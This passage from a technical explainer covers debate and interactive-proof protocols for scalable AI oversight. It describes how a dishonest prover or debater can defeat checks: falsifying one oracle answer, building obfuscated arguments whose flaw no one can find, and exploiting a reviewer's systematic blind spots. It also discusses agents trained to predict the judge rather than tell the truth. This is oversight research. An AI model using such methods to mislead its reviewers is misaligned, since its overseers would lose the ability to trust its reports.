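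The verifier could try to fill the gap with a polynomial that matches the judge on the real questions. If the four answers are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the simplest such polynomial equals 17*a* + 61*b* + 74*c* + 43*d* at (20, 7). The verifier needs all four answers to calculate this, and with those it could do the count itself. If the questions have *n*-bit numbers, it needs 2ⁿ answers.

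No protocol with a single prover can avoid the problem in general. Relative to a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin tosses, one prover can't establish everything in PSPACE. Suppose a prover claims that an even number of 2¹⁰⁰ questions have the answer yes. Given enough time, a computer with little memory could check this by going through the questions and using one bit to track whether the number of yeses so far is even or odd. But a dishonest prover can pretend that one answer is different and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. A verifier that asks a trillion of the questions has almost no chance of asking that one.

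In a debate, Bob can halve the dispute each round, as he did with the count of primes, until after 100 rounds one question is left for the judge to answer. This works with any oracle, because the judge only has to answer a real question.

Protocols with separated provers, like those with a single prover, rely on polynomials, so they fall short of NEXP relative to a random oracle. Cross-examination doesn't need polynomials and still reaches NEXP relative to the same oracle. The table compares the provers that each class requires.

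| Claims to settle | Fully specified computation | Computation with any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, possibly malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two separated provers, possibly colluding | Two competing provers, each able to question copies of the other |
| RE (whatever a program could confirm in finite time, however long) | Two separated provers that share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers that can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

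The last row is only of theoretical interest, because no real agent has unlimited memory. The results in the first two rows are why researchers applying these theorems to AI have concentrated on competing provers. Chen and colleagues report that UK AISI's alignment team considers an interactive proof result relevant to AI safety only if it relativises.

This is a rule of thumb, and a useful exception may turn up, because nobody has defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result and methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule also applies only if the check depends on something like human judgement. A reviewer checking whether a program passed a fixed set of tests can use the algebraic protocols. A result can also relativise without being useful in practice. An oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the machines, which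 may be unable to work out the answers they need.

### One altered answer

PSPACE contains problems far too large for any real agent. For an agent with realistic computing power, the practical question is whether a verifier can check a computation that consults a human 10,000 times without asking the human nearly as often. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that no single-prover protocol can do this for every computation. (The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle is a random function.)

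Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a human would approve all 10,000 of its passages, and the human would reject exactly one. The prover can pretend that the human approves this passage too and then follow the honest protocol, so that every other step of its work is correct. A verifier that asks the human about 100 passages has a 1% chance of including the bad one. To have a 99% chance, it would have to ask about 9,900.

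Further conversation doesn't help, because the prover sends the messages an honest prover would send if the human had approved everything. Cryptography doesn't help either, because changing one answer takes the prover almost no computation.

Debate avoids this problem because Bob can point to the bad passage, and the judge then reads only that one. Chen and colleagues would rather not depend on Bob. They worry most about the assumption that one debater is truthful, because it rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be false in a particular setting. They make assumptions about the computation or the oracle instead. A designer can at least examine a task before handing it over, while an agent's motives are harder to examine.

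### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose an agent translates a manual of 10,000 sentences, and the buyer accepts the work if a bilingual reader would approve at least 95% of them. If the reader would approve only 90%, the agent has to lie about 500 sentences to get the translation accepted. A buyer who asks the reader about 90 random sentences has a 99% chance of catching a lie.

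As with the conference schedule, the buyer needs 459 checks if only 1% of the answers are false, whether the computation uses ten thousand answers or ten million.

Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol uses a hash, as in Kilian's method, to fix the prover's answers before the checks begin:

1. The prover lists every question that the computation asks, with the human's answer to each. It hashes the list and sends the root.
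2. It uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation accepts if the answers on the list are right. The human isn't involved, because the verifier treats the answers as ordinary data.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals the question and answer at each. The verifier puts these questions to the human and rejects if any answer differs.

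If the claim is false, the computation can accept only if more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong. With ε at 1%, a verifier that asks 200 questions has about a 13% chance of missing all the wrong answers. Asking more questions or repeating the check reduces that chance.

The hash makes the soundness computational. To get statistical soundness, Chen and colleagues use a proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long string and has to reject it if it differs in many places from every acceptable string. The verifier may accept a bad string that is close to an acceptable one. Robustness makes this weaker guarantee sufficient, because if the claim is false, the true list of questions and answers differs in many places from any list that would make the computation accept.

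A proof of proximity normally assumes that the verifier can look up entries itself. Here the verifier has to get them from the prover and check each one. It checks the answer by asking the human, and it uses Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's layered protocol to check that the computation really asks this question at this point. That protocol works here if the questions depend only on the original input.

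### When one answer leads to the next question

The second question put to a human reviewer often depends on the answer to the first. The layered protocol can't check such a question on its own, because the oracle's earlier answer helped to produce it. Chen and colleagues sort the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from lower levels. The verifier starts at the top and uses one proof of proximity per level to work down to the questions that depend only on the input.

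This isn't yet sound. A proof of proximity shows only that some list close to the true one leads to the next level's questions. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing what the verifier asks. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each level's list at the start.

A small example shows how a checksum can identify a list. It compares the true list 0, 1, 1, 0 with the four lists that differ from it in one place. For each list, we compute the sum of the entries and the sum of the entries after multiplying each by its position.

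| List | Sum | Sum weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 0 (true) | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 9 |

No two lists close to the truth have the same pair of sums, so once the prover has sent a pair, it can match at most one of them. Lists further from the truth may share a checksum, but the proof of proximity already deals with those. Unlike a hash, this method doesn't rely on any problem being hard to solve. However, the checksum grows with the number of errors it has to allow for, which is 10,000 for a million answers and ε at 1%.

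Chen and colleagues give the resources needed by each of their four protocols, one of which is for low-degree oracles. In the table, *n* is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions the computation asks, *d* is the number of levels and *D* is the depth of the circuit. The statistical protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Soundness | Oracle answers the verifier needs | Rounds | Verifier's time |
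|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | Statistical | σ/ε | *D* | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, questions depend on answers | Statistical | σ*d*/ε | *dD* | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, with a hash | Computational | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + *n* |
| Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | Logarithmic | *n* |

Statistical soundness requires much more computing time from the verifier. With a million questions, a depth of 1,000 and ε at 1%, the term εℓ*D* is ten million. A machine can handle that, and the human still gives only a small number of answers if there are few levels.

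### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because humans make mistakes, so a verdict that a few different answers would overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

Yet their own main example, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, is as fragile as a task can be, and so is a code change with a single back door. Asking more people about each passage doesn't change this. Suppose seven people judge each of the contract's 10,000 passages and all seven would reject the one bad passage. The prover then has to falsify four answers out of 70,000, or one in 17,500. At 2/ε checks, the verifier needs 35,000 human answers, while one person could judge the whole contract with 10,000. Majority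 voting protects against careless judges, but it doesn't spread a single flaw over many answers. To do that, a designer would need overlapping questions, so that one bad passage affects a large share of the answers. Chen and colleagues leave a formal theory of redundancy as an open problem.

Rules with a threshold are fragile near it. If the reader in the translation example would approve 94.9% of the sentences, the agent has to lie about only ten of them to reach the threshold. Chen and colleagues' definition requires a safety margin for every possible input. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) requires less. Supporting a false claim must take many false answers, but a true claim can be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

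Even an honest prover can fail the checks. It needs the human's answer to every question in the computation, but asking for them all would save no human effort, so in practice it would have to predict them. If its predictions are right 99.9% of the time, it passes 200 checks with a probability of 82%, and at 99% accuracy the probability falls to 13%. The probability is also 13% if the prover predicts perfectly but the human gives a different answer on a second reading 1% of the time. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to tell an honest prover from a liar.

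Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols, and they leave finding realistic tasks that are robust enough to future work. They also point out that their verifier must have a full description of the computation, even though it is too weak to carry out the computation itself. Nobody has such a description for the task "decide whether this program is safe". It would have to be a list of questions whose answers determine whether the program is safe.

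### One question to a polynomial

Robustness isn't necessary if the oracle has enough structure. In Chen and colleagues' other case, the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, and anyone can ask for its value at any point in a field. The prover commits to two polynomials, *G* and *F*. *G*(1) is the first question in the computation, *G*(2) is the second, and so on, and *F* gives the answers in the same way. The prover then uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point *u*, obtains *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*).

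This single query is enough because substituting *G* into the oracle's polynomial gives another polynomial of fairly low degree. It either equals *F* everywhere or agrees with it at relatively few points, so one false answer among a million makes the two differ almost everywhere. With a million questions and an oracle of degree ten, the two polynomials agree at no more than ten million points if they differ at all. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the verifier has less than one chance in 10³¹ of picking one of those points.

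At a random point, however, *G*(*u*) is almost always a field element like the 20 in sum-check, not a real question, so a human can't answer it. The protocol suits databases better, because an operator can extend any table of data to a low-degree polynomial and answer queries about it. Each answer generally depends on every entry in the table, as the value at (20, 7) did, so the operator has to do a lot of work and the verifier has to trust the result. Chen and colleagues regard this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. A protocol of this kind might apply to human judgement if human judgement had such a structure, but nobody has shown that it does.

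### Signed answers

Goldwasser and Kalai turn the protocol for robust computations into a certificate that the prover can extend as it works. An AI agent that talks to a user for hours could keep a short proof of everything it has computed and update it after each step without storing the whole history. The verifier uses a secret key to hide which answers it will check.

Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that the secrecy matters. Consider a computation that asks *Q* questions and reports the majority answer. Suppose anyone can check the certificate, using a short public key, a fixed procedure with no coin tosses, and far fewer than *Q* questions. A prover can then get a false claim accepted, even one that depends on many false answers. If a prover can work out which answers the verifier will check, it can put its false answers elsewhere.

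Their other approach requires the oracle to sign each answer. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that a particular source gave a particular answer to a particular question, and only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The prover then shows that it ran the computation correctly on signed answers. Because the prover can't alter any answer without forging a signature, the computation needn't be robust, so this approach also works for the contract with one bad passage. The verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything.

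Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, arrived at signed answers independently, while studying claims about confidential data. For example, a company may want to prove that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A partner who wants to repeat a test has to submit the molecule, and so learns what it is. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid such leaks for all computations with an oracle, even if the verifier may run for as long as the computation itself. Debate doesn't help, because a dishonest debater who knows the secret can reveal it, and if only the honest debater knows it, the impossibility proof still applies. If the test results are signed, the company can prove its claim without revealing anything else about the molecule.

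Signatures move the trust to the signer, who must sign only genuine answers and keep the key safe. They also remove the saving in human effort. A prover can predict what a human would say, but it can't predict a signature, so the human has to answer every question in the computation. This is reasonable for a laboratory or a database that would have answered anyway, but a reviewer who hoped to read 200 passages instead of 10,000 would still have to read all 10,000.

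### When the judge is wrong

In all of these theorems, the right answer to a question is by definition the oracle's answer. If a human judge makes a mistake, the protocol treats the wrong answer as correct.

The debate about prime numbers shows the effect. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime. If Alice gives the true count, Bob keeps disputing the half that contains 9 until the judge has to rule on 9 itself, and Alice loses. If she claims seven primes and counts 9 among them, Bob can't beat her. Training would therefore teach both debaters to argue for seven. They would learn to predict the judge instead of telling the truth, even though the protocol worked as designed.

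In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving imagine a procedure, *M*, that would put a large number of questions to humans, typically at the ends of a branching tree of subquestions. Running *M* in full would be impractical, and debate is a way to find out what it would conclude with much less work. The theorems cover only whether debate finds that conclusion. Hilton and Irving treat the safety of the conclusion, given how real humans answer, as a separate assumption. It depends on choices that the theorems take as given, such as when to consult the humans, whether to show them counterarguments and how to train them.

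Hilton and Irving model the human as giving each answer with some probability, which lets them distinguish noise from systematic error. A majority vote reduces noise. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine judges is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But if the judges share a systematic error, such as believing that 9 is prime, the majority is wrong too. Different wordings of a question may help if they don't all trigger the same misconception. Spot checks don't help, because the verifier compares the prover's answer with that of a judge who makes the same mistake.

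A robust computation can tolerate some systematic errors, as long as they affect only a small share of the answers it uses. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this, because the agent influences which questions the judge answers. Suppose a reviewer is reliable except about bugs that appear when two processes run at the same time, and only 1% of questions about ordinary code concern such bugs. An agent that has learned of this weakness can write a code change for which half the questions concern them.

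Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training pushes an agent's mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent isn't scheming. They focus on research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They doubt existing forms of debate can handle such tasks, because a judge has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all contain the same error.

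Hilton and Irving note that both UK AISI's sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point, and they offer only a partial remedy. AISI lists as an open problem whether it would help to give more weight to answers in which human raters express more confidence. This should help if judges know when they are unsure, but it would also give a judge who is mistakenly certain that 9 is prime more weight than one who has doubts.

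## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Debate can fail even with a judge who never makes a mistake. If Alice makes a false claim, Bob has to show the judge where her argument goes wrong, and the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes he has unlimited computing power to find the error. A real debater has limited computing power and may know that Alice's argument contains an error without being able to find it. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

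### Debates about physics

Researchers noticed the problem in 2020, in debates between people. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which one debater defended the right answer to a physics question and another defended a wrong one. The topics included icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who could follow an argument but found the physics hard. They had answered all five questions in a reasoning test correctly but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

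The dishonest side found several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each one.

| Trick | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Giving vague answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state explicit claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round |
| Making true claims that are misleading when taken together | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims support |
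| Changing what a word means later in the debate | Cross-examination |
| Asking the same question again and again | Choosing the next claim costs a debater a small part of the score |
| Overstating certainty | A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

Nobody can copy a person for cross-examination, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. The scoring rule was necessary because a judge who picks the better prediction rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a dishonest debater who says 99.99% wins 98% of the time.

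None of these rules stopped the dishonest side from presenting a long argument with very few flaws. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. To defend a wrong answer, Alice picks a related claim that would support it and has about an even chance of being true. She then defends this claim in the same way, and so on.

They also give a version in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false. To defend "*A*", she picks another such statement, *B*, and claims both "*B*" and "*B* implies *A*". She defends "*A* implies *F*" in the same way with a statement *C*. The table shows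 which of her four new claims are false in each case.

| Case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* false, *B* true | *B* implies *A* |
| *A* false, *B* false | If *B* implies *A*, then *A* |
| *A* true, *C* true | *C* implies that *A* implies *F* |
| *A* true, *C* false | If *C* implies that *A* implies *F*, then *A* implies *F* |

Neither debater knows which case is real, so each claim has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the false one.

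Bob can't win by insisting that one of the claims must be false, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about any long argument that is true. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments from the experiments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

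An experienced physicist may sense that an argument is needlessly messy, but it's hard to convey this to a judge. The judge also can't reject an argument for differing from the way the debater reached the answer, because an honest expert may have relied on intuition and then had to construct a long argument for the layperson.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described misleading arguments that take so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience. Barnes and Christiano later found that people can often construct hard-to-refute arguments in ordinary language. Their evidence is informal, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

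### A factor somewhere

Number theory provides a cleaner example. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so the calculation shows that 91 is composite without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and quickly recognises composite numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers in general, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

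Suppose *N* is the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each, and Alice claims that *N* is prime. She splits the possible factors, up to the square root of *N*, into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters have run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that one of the ranges does contain a factor. Bob picks a range, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until one number is left. The judge then tries to divide *N* by that number.

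This takes about 1,024 rounds. If Bob chose correctly every time, his choices would give the smaller factor in binary, so he would have factored *N*. If he picks the wrong range even once, all of Alice's remaining claims are true and she wins. Lying takes her almost no computation, because she can answer "no factor" every time.

The earlier theorem fails when Bob's computing power is limited. In the debate about the number of primes, the proof of soundness relied on Bob naming a false subtotal whenever Alice's total was false. At least one of her two subtotals must still be false, but working out which one may be infeasible. Bob then has a winning reply in every round but can't compute it. This can happen even when the original question is easy, because Alice chooses how to split it.

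Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. In their version, the honest debater proves that a primality test is reliable and shows that *N* fails it. The dishonest debater can reply that some unknown step of the proof must be wrong. But the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, while a factor of *N* would be hard to find. They saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics.

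They conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP with randomised checking. Researchers still treat the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that Bob can only guess at random where the flaw is. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments as the main reason debate might not reach the same conclusion as the much longer procedure it replaces.

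### Writing out every step

In their paper on doubly-efficient debate (ICML 2024), Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by no longer splitting claims into hard subclaims. The debaters and the judge agree on a program with *T* steps, some of which may involve asking a human a question.

1. Alice runs the program, predicting the human's answers, and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob runs it too and names a step that he says is wrong.
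3. The judge looks up the earlier results that this step uses and carries it out, asking the human one question if necessary. Alice wins if her result for the step is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by running the program himself. For a program with *T* steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the human. For a program with a billion steps, log *T* is about 30. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

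In this version, the judge reads only selected parts of Alice's record, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues count as a form of cross-examination. They also prove a theorem that doesn't use cross-examination, based on the earlier bisection in which Alice states midpoints. Bob can identify a false half by running the program from the state Alice gave. If the memory has size *S*, the judge needs time proportional to *S* log *T*.

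Alice can't obfuscate in either version, because the program consists of small steps that Bob can repeat. If the program is the Miller–Rabin test, she has to write out the test, which shows that *N* is composite. If the program tries every possible factor, she has to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, which she can't do, and she can't replace them with the claim "there is no factor in this range".

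The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain that for a code change, the agent would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Debate then saves time only for the judge. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that if the debaters can write everything down, a model trained to imitate a human checker could simply read it all. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note that doubly-efficient debate solves a more limited class of problems than later protocols, which go back to splitting claims.

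The theorem also assumes that both debaters know what the human would answer. As with a single prover, an honest Alice can lose if she predicts those answers wrongly, and Bob needs to find only one mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough.

### When human answers vary

Different people may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random. Alice might exploit this by choosing a series of unlikely answers that suits her, like the 1,000 coins that all came up heads. The protocol therefore makes the two debaters choose each answer at random together:

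1. Alice states the probability that the next bit in the record is 1. Suppose she says 75%.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.70 and 0.85 give 0.55.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most Alice's probability. Here it is, since 0.55 is less than 0.75.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong. The judge then collects many answers to that one question, and Alice loses if the share of yeses is too far from her figure.
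5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit in the record is the verdict.

The sum in the second step is uniformly random if either debater follows the rules, so a dishonest debater can't influence it.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks raters about that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

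Small errors in Alice's probabilities can add up. Suppose a program accepts a contract only if the answers to 10,000 questions are all yes. The program always accepts if every answer is certain to be yes, but only 37% of the time if each is yes with probability 99.99%. Bob would have to detect errors of a hundredth of a percentage point, and the judge would have to confirm them.

The theorem therefore limits how sensitive the program can be. A program is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the program's chance of accepting by no more than *K*δ. The contract program has a *K* of 10,000. A program that picks one passage at random and asks only about it has a *K* of 1. For a majority vote over *T* questions that divide people almost evenly, *K* is close to the square root of *T*.

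The number of human answers the judge needs doesn't depend on the length of the program, but it grows with *K*² and is still very large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* equal to 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to one question to check Alice's probability to within about 0.17 percentage points. If *K* is 10, the judge needs about two billion. A sharper proof might reduce these numbers, but estimating a probability this precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of answers. The protocol also saves no answers once *K* reaches about √*T*, so it doesn't help with the close majority vote.

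With these costs, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would bring both error rates below 1%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof, with slightly different rules and constants, that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

### Solutions that Alice has to find

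So far, the program has been fixed in advance. The researcher might instead ask Alice to design the caffeine review herself and justify her plan. The plan and justification together form a witness, a proposed solution that a program can check. Alice announces the witness at the start, and the debate continues as before. The program checks each part of the justification and then carries out the plan.

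This extends doubly-efficient debate to problems in NP, or in MA if human answers vary. The debaters' running time doesn't include the time Alice takes to find the witness, which may be much longer. If she can't find one, she can't establish the claim even if it's true. As Chiesa and colleagues point out, Bob and the judge both receive the witness, so this version is unsuitable when Alice has to keep her solution secret.

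The table compares the versions for a fixed program, leaving out constant factors. Supplying a witness adds little to these costs.

| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Alice states midpoints | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| Fixed answers, Alice writes out every step | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Varying answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

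### Human and machine intuition

An AI agent may reach an answer in far fewer steps than it needs to explain the answer to a human, because it may have learned shortcuts during training from more data than any person could read. Standard assumptions in complexity theory suggest that the explanation is only polynomially longer than the agent's own reasoning, but this can still be far too long. If the agent takes a million steps and the explanation takes the cube of that number, the explanation is 10¹⁸ steps long.

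Brown-Cohen and Irving model this situation with two oracles in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). One represents human judgement and the other the machine's intuition. Either can return "I don't know". The machine oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, and some others. They also assume that a longer program that consults only the human oracle can reproduce any answer from the machine oracle.

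Splitting would save a lot of work if it were sound. Suppose an agent's reasoning uses 1,000 machine judgements, and explaining each one takes 1,000 steps that a human can check. A full explanation would take a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice lists her 1,000 judgements, Bob disputes one, and she explains only that one, so she writes about 2,000 steps in total. Bob then disputes one step of her explanation, and the judge checks it.

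The saving disappears if Alice claims to know answers that the machine oracle can't give. She can include 1,000 questions for which the oracle returns "I don't know" and make up the answers so that exactly one is wrong. Bob learns nothing from consulting the same oracle, so he has to work through all million steps to be sure of finding the wrong answer. In the example of the large number *N*, the made-up answers are Alice's claims that the ranges contain no factor.

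Bob might be able to show that Alice is only pretending to know. He could choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some range. Bob already knows the answer, so if the copy says there is no factor when there is one, he has caught it making up an answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving call such a question a trapdoor instance. The method works only if the copy can't tell Bob's questions from the ones in the real debate.

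Bob can't always create such questions. In some puzzles, the solver must find an input whose hash has a particular form, such as a long run of zeros. To create one with a known solution, Bob would have to solve it first. If any hash can be the target, he can create a question by picking an input and computing its hash. Many real questions may be closer to the first kind.

The copy can also reply "I don't know". To use this against Alice, Bob would have to show that his question is about as hard as the ones she claims to have answered. In the discussion under their post, someone replying to this objection concedes that nobody knows how to state such a similarity condition usefully.

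### Debaters of unequal ability

Doubly-efficient debate works even when one debater is much more capable than the other. An honest Bob who can run the agreed program and predict the human's answers can defeat a much more powerful Alice, because a wrong step in her argument is still wrong however capable she is. A less capable model could therefore check a stronger one, if the stronger one can write its argument as a program the weaker one can run. Bob has no such guarantee if he can't run the program or misjudges what the human would say.

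When the debaters split claims instead, a stronger Alice can choose subclaims that she can settle and Bob can't. Making the debaters equally powerful doesn't rule this out. Alice could pick the two primes and multiply them to get *N*, so she would know the factors and Bob wouldn't, even if he were a copy of her. Irving and colleagues proposed access to Alice's activations, which might reveal factors that she knows. It wouldn't reveal the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

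The judge might also give Bob more computing power than Alice. The discussion of the two-oracle model suggests this for questions such as "what is the best design?", where Alice offers the best answer she has found so far and further work would turn up a better one. With more time, Bob can often find that better answer. The judge can run the debate twice, giving the extra time to a different debater each time, and see whether the verdict changes. This won't work for the large number *N*, because Bob may find nothing useful until he has a factor, and he may not find one even with a thousand times Alice's computing power.

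## Prover-estimator debate

In the debate about the large number *N*, Bob knows that Alice's claim is false, but he loses because he can't tell which range contains a factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob doesn't need to know this. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, and Alice then chooses which one to examine further. She earns a reward by showing that his probabilities are wrong, so she gains nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

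Code reviewers are often in Bob's position. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and its author may not know where they are either.

### How a debate proceeds

Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and Alice receives a small payment if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

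1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A simple program that everyone has agreed on works out from the answers to the subclaims whether the claim holds. It might, for example, require all of them to be true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they depend on one another, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
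4. The protocol draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, and the program turns them into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

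After *d* rounds of splitting, a human judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the program's verdict in the last payment.

Suppose Bob gives a 60% probability to the claim that a function works. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into "it accepts valid input" and "it rejects invalid input". If Bob says there is a 90% chance that both are true, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains 0.3 on average. If he says 60% again, she gains nothing yet, but she can pursue whichever subclaim he underestimates until the human decides.

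The protocol multiplies each payment by a weight that grows by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the initial payment has weight 1/4,096. The payments in the five rounds have weights 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the payment based on human judgement has weight 1.

### One false subclaim among ten

Suppose Alice again claims that *N* is prime, this time splitting the possible factors into ten ranges. Both debaters know that exactly one of her ten claims is false, but they can only guess which. Bob therefore gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. This fits his earlier estimate that *N* is certainly composite, so Alice gains nothing from the check in step 4.

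Alice now picks a range. Nine times in ten, her claim about it is true, and Bob's estimate of 90% is too low by only 0.1. If the human decides at this point and Alice has said "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. In an ordinary debate where Bob had to guess the false range, Alice would have won nine times in ten.

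Splitting the range again doesn't help Alice. Bob gives each of the ten smaller ranges a 1% chance of containing a factor, so his error is usually about 0.01. The payments grow each round, but Alice's average gain is still zero whatever their size.

### What an honest Alice needs

An honest Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe her abilities by a class of strategies, 𝒜, which might contain everything a neural network of a given size can compute. A way of splitting a question is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the question, every subclaim at every level, and the basic questions at the bottom. The strategy may fail on a small fraction γ of questions. Splitting the possible factors of *N* into ranges isn't 𝒜-provable if no strategy in 𝒜 can find the factors.

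Her argument must also be stable. A split is ρ-stable if errors in Bob's probabilities grow by at most a factor of ρ from the subclaims to the claim. That is, if Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth (1 if the subclaim is true, 0 if it is false), then the verdict on the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If a claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, and all ten are true, ρ is 10. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false, with a 10% chance for each, which makes the claim look certain to be false. If any one of the ten would be enough to establish the claim, ρ is only 1, because Bob would have to suppose that all ten are false.

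### The error in the first version

The June 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. A corrected version followed in July 2026.

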